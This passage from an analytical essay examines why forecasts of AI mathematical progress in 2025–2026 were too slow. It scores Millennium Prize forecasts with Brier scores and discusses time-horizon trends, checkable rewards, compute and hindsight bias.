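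A further assumption is that a long task is a single piece of work. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people or AI systems could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals the next fault. Years of work on a conjecture may include long periods like that, but they also include testing many separate ideas that fail, and AI agents can test such ideas in parallel.

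By comparison, errors in the starting horizon have little effect on the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

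The same horizon can understate what AI does with a famous conjecture and greatly overstate what it does in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google about research tasks inside the companies. He reports that, at 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

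### Scoring the Millennium forecasts twice

Some forecasters directly estimated the chance of a Millennium solution instead of extrapolating trends. The median LEAP expert gave 20% by the end of 2030, and the superforecaster Dan Mayland, whom Reynolds interviewed, gave 40%. Their scores depend on whether the event was AI solving one of the problems, which happened in September 2026, or a solution satisfying the prize rules by the deadline, which has not happened yet.

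| Forecast | Probability | Brier score for the mathematical event | Provisional score under the prize rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert, by end of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by end of 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| LEAP's median expert, by end of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by end of 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The last column assumes that no solution meets the rules in time. For 2027 this is nearly certain because of the two-year wait. The 2030 scores are provisional, and a prize awarded before the deadline would change them to 0.64 for the 20% forecast and 0.36 for the 40% forecast. Which forecast scores better therefore depends on journals, referees and the Clay Mathematics Institute. The 40% forecast has the better expected score only if the chance of a prize by the end of 2030 is above 30%.

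Navier–Stokes is the more likely of the two solved problems to meet that deadline. OpenAI published a written proof that solutions can break down, and the rules accept an answer in either direction. The Riemann proof still had no conventional paper in early December 2026. The rules also exclude supplementary material from a solution's author, so a Lean file sent to the institute presumably would not make up for an unclear paper. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged that it had written its rules when formal proof checking was much less developed, but said that their principles remained valid and that an unhurried evaluation was still valuable. It gave no sign that it would speed up the process.

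In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 26.5% chance that a question without the two-year wait would resolve yes before 2030. Judged by the mathematical result alone, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.54. The score will be the same under the question's own rules if a journal accepts OpenAI's proof by the end of 2029 and Metaculus agrees that the AI worked independently.

Scoring by the mathematical event is somewhat unfair to Mayland, who deliberately allowed for the two-year wait. His 2% for 2027 was a forecast of the formal process, and probably an excellent one. The experts' 20% is harder to defend as a view of AI, because a forecaster who used only the historical rate of solutions would have given 19% and scored 0.66, almost the same as the experts.

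### Why the forecasts were too slow

One common explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as it can in mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models do clearly worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI ability.

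Checkable rewards help explain why AI advanced faster in mathematics than in management or philosophy. They do not explain why AI went so far beyond its software horizon in mathematics, since computers can check much of software too. Checkable rewards were also already known in 2025. AlphaProof had been trained on feedback from Lean, and several LEAP forecasters were optimistic partly because proofs can be checked.

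Computing power and the number of attempts explain more of the difference. A company can try thousands of conjectures and publish its successes, whereas a software customer needs one particular program to work. The Erdős results and the October release fit this pattern. The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes are an extreme case of using more computing power on one problem. But quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's model produced the unit distance disproof in one attempt and most of the October results came from one agent given one prompt.

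Wide knowledge explains those results better, and Litt gave this explanation when he conceded his bet. It also helps explain why human time was such a poor guide to difficulty, since some problems stay open largely because few people know both of the relevant fields. A model that knows more methods also gains more from each additional attempt.

Forecasters may also have relied too much on the pace of human careers, though the evidence for this is indirect. The time-horizon calculation has a similar flaw because it measures every problem by the hours a human would need. There is clearer evidence that forecasters updated slowly. In spring 2026, after at least two years of faster doubling, the median LEAP expert's forecast still fitted the old trend of doubling every seven months.

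### Hindsight and selective memory

All these explanations come from people who know the outcome. In July 2025 the horizon calculation could have given anything from five months to six years, depending on the doubling time and the assumed length of an open problem. The two-month doubling time gives 14 months for a month-long task, close to the actual interval before the Navier–Stokes proof, but choosing it now for that reason fits the method to the answer. The estimate of 66 successes among 4,000 month-long tasks has the same weakness, because nobody seems to have published it in 2025 and the other curve would have ruled those successes out.

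It is also easy to remember only the bold forecasters who were right. Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve a Millennium Prize Problem within 18 months. That period ended in July 2026, and a rival company's model solved one less than two months later. His forecast was close if applied to AI in general, but other bold forecasts failed. AI had not reached Greenblatt's eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters, resolved as "no", and no AI reached even 50% that year.

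The AI Digest survey allows a fairer comparison because it kept everyone's answers. Epoch AI separated people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 from those who expected this later. In 2025, the first group made more aggressive forecasts of AI benchmark scores but was no more accurate. Its average accuracy score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others (higher is better), and the difference was not statistically significant.

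Unpublished failures are a different kind of selection. They don't change the measured interval, which ends with the first correct proof regardless of how many attempts failed before it, but they do affect what we can infer from it about the next problem. OpenAI's model obtained a result on 372 of about 4,000 problems in October, so even then, a forecaster who picked one of those problems in advance and bet that the model would make progress on it would have had about a nine in ten chance of losing.
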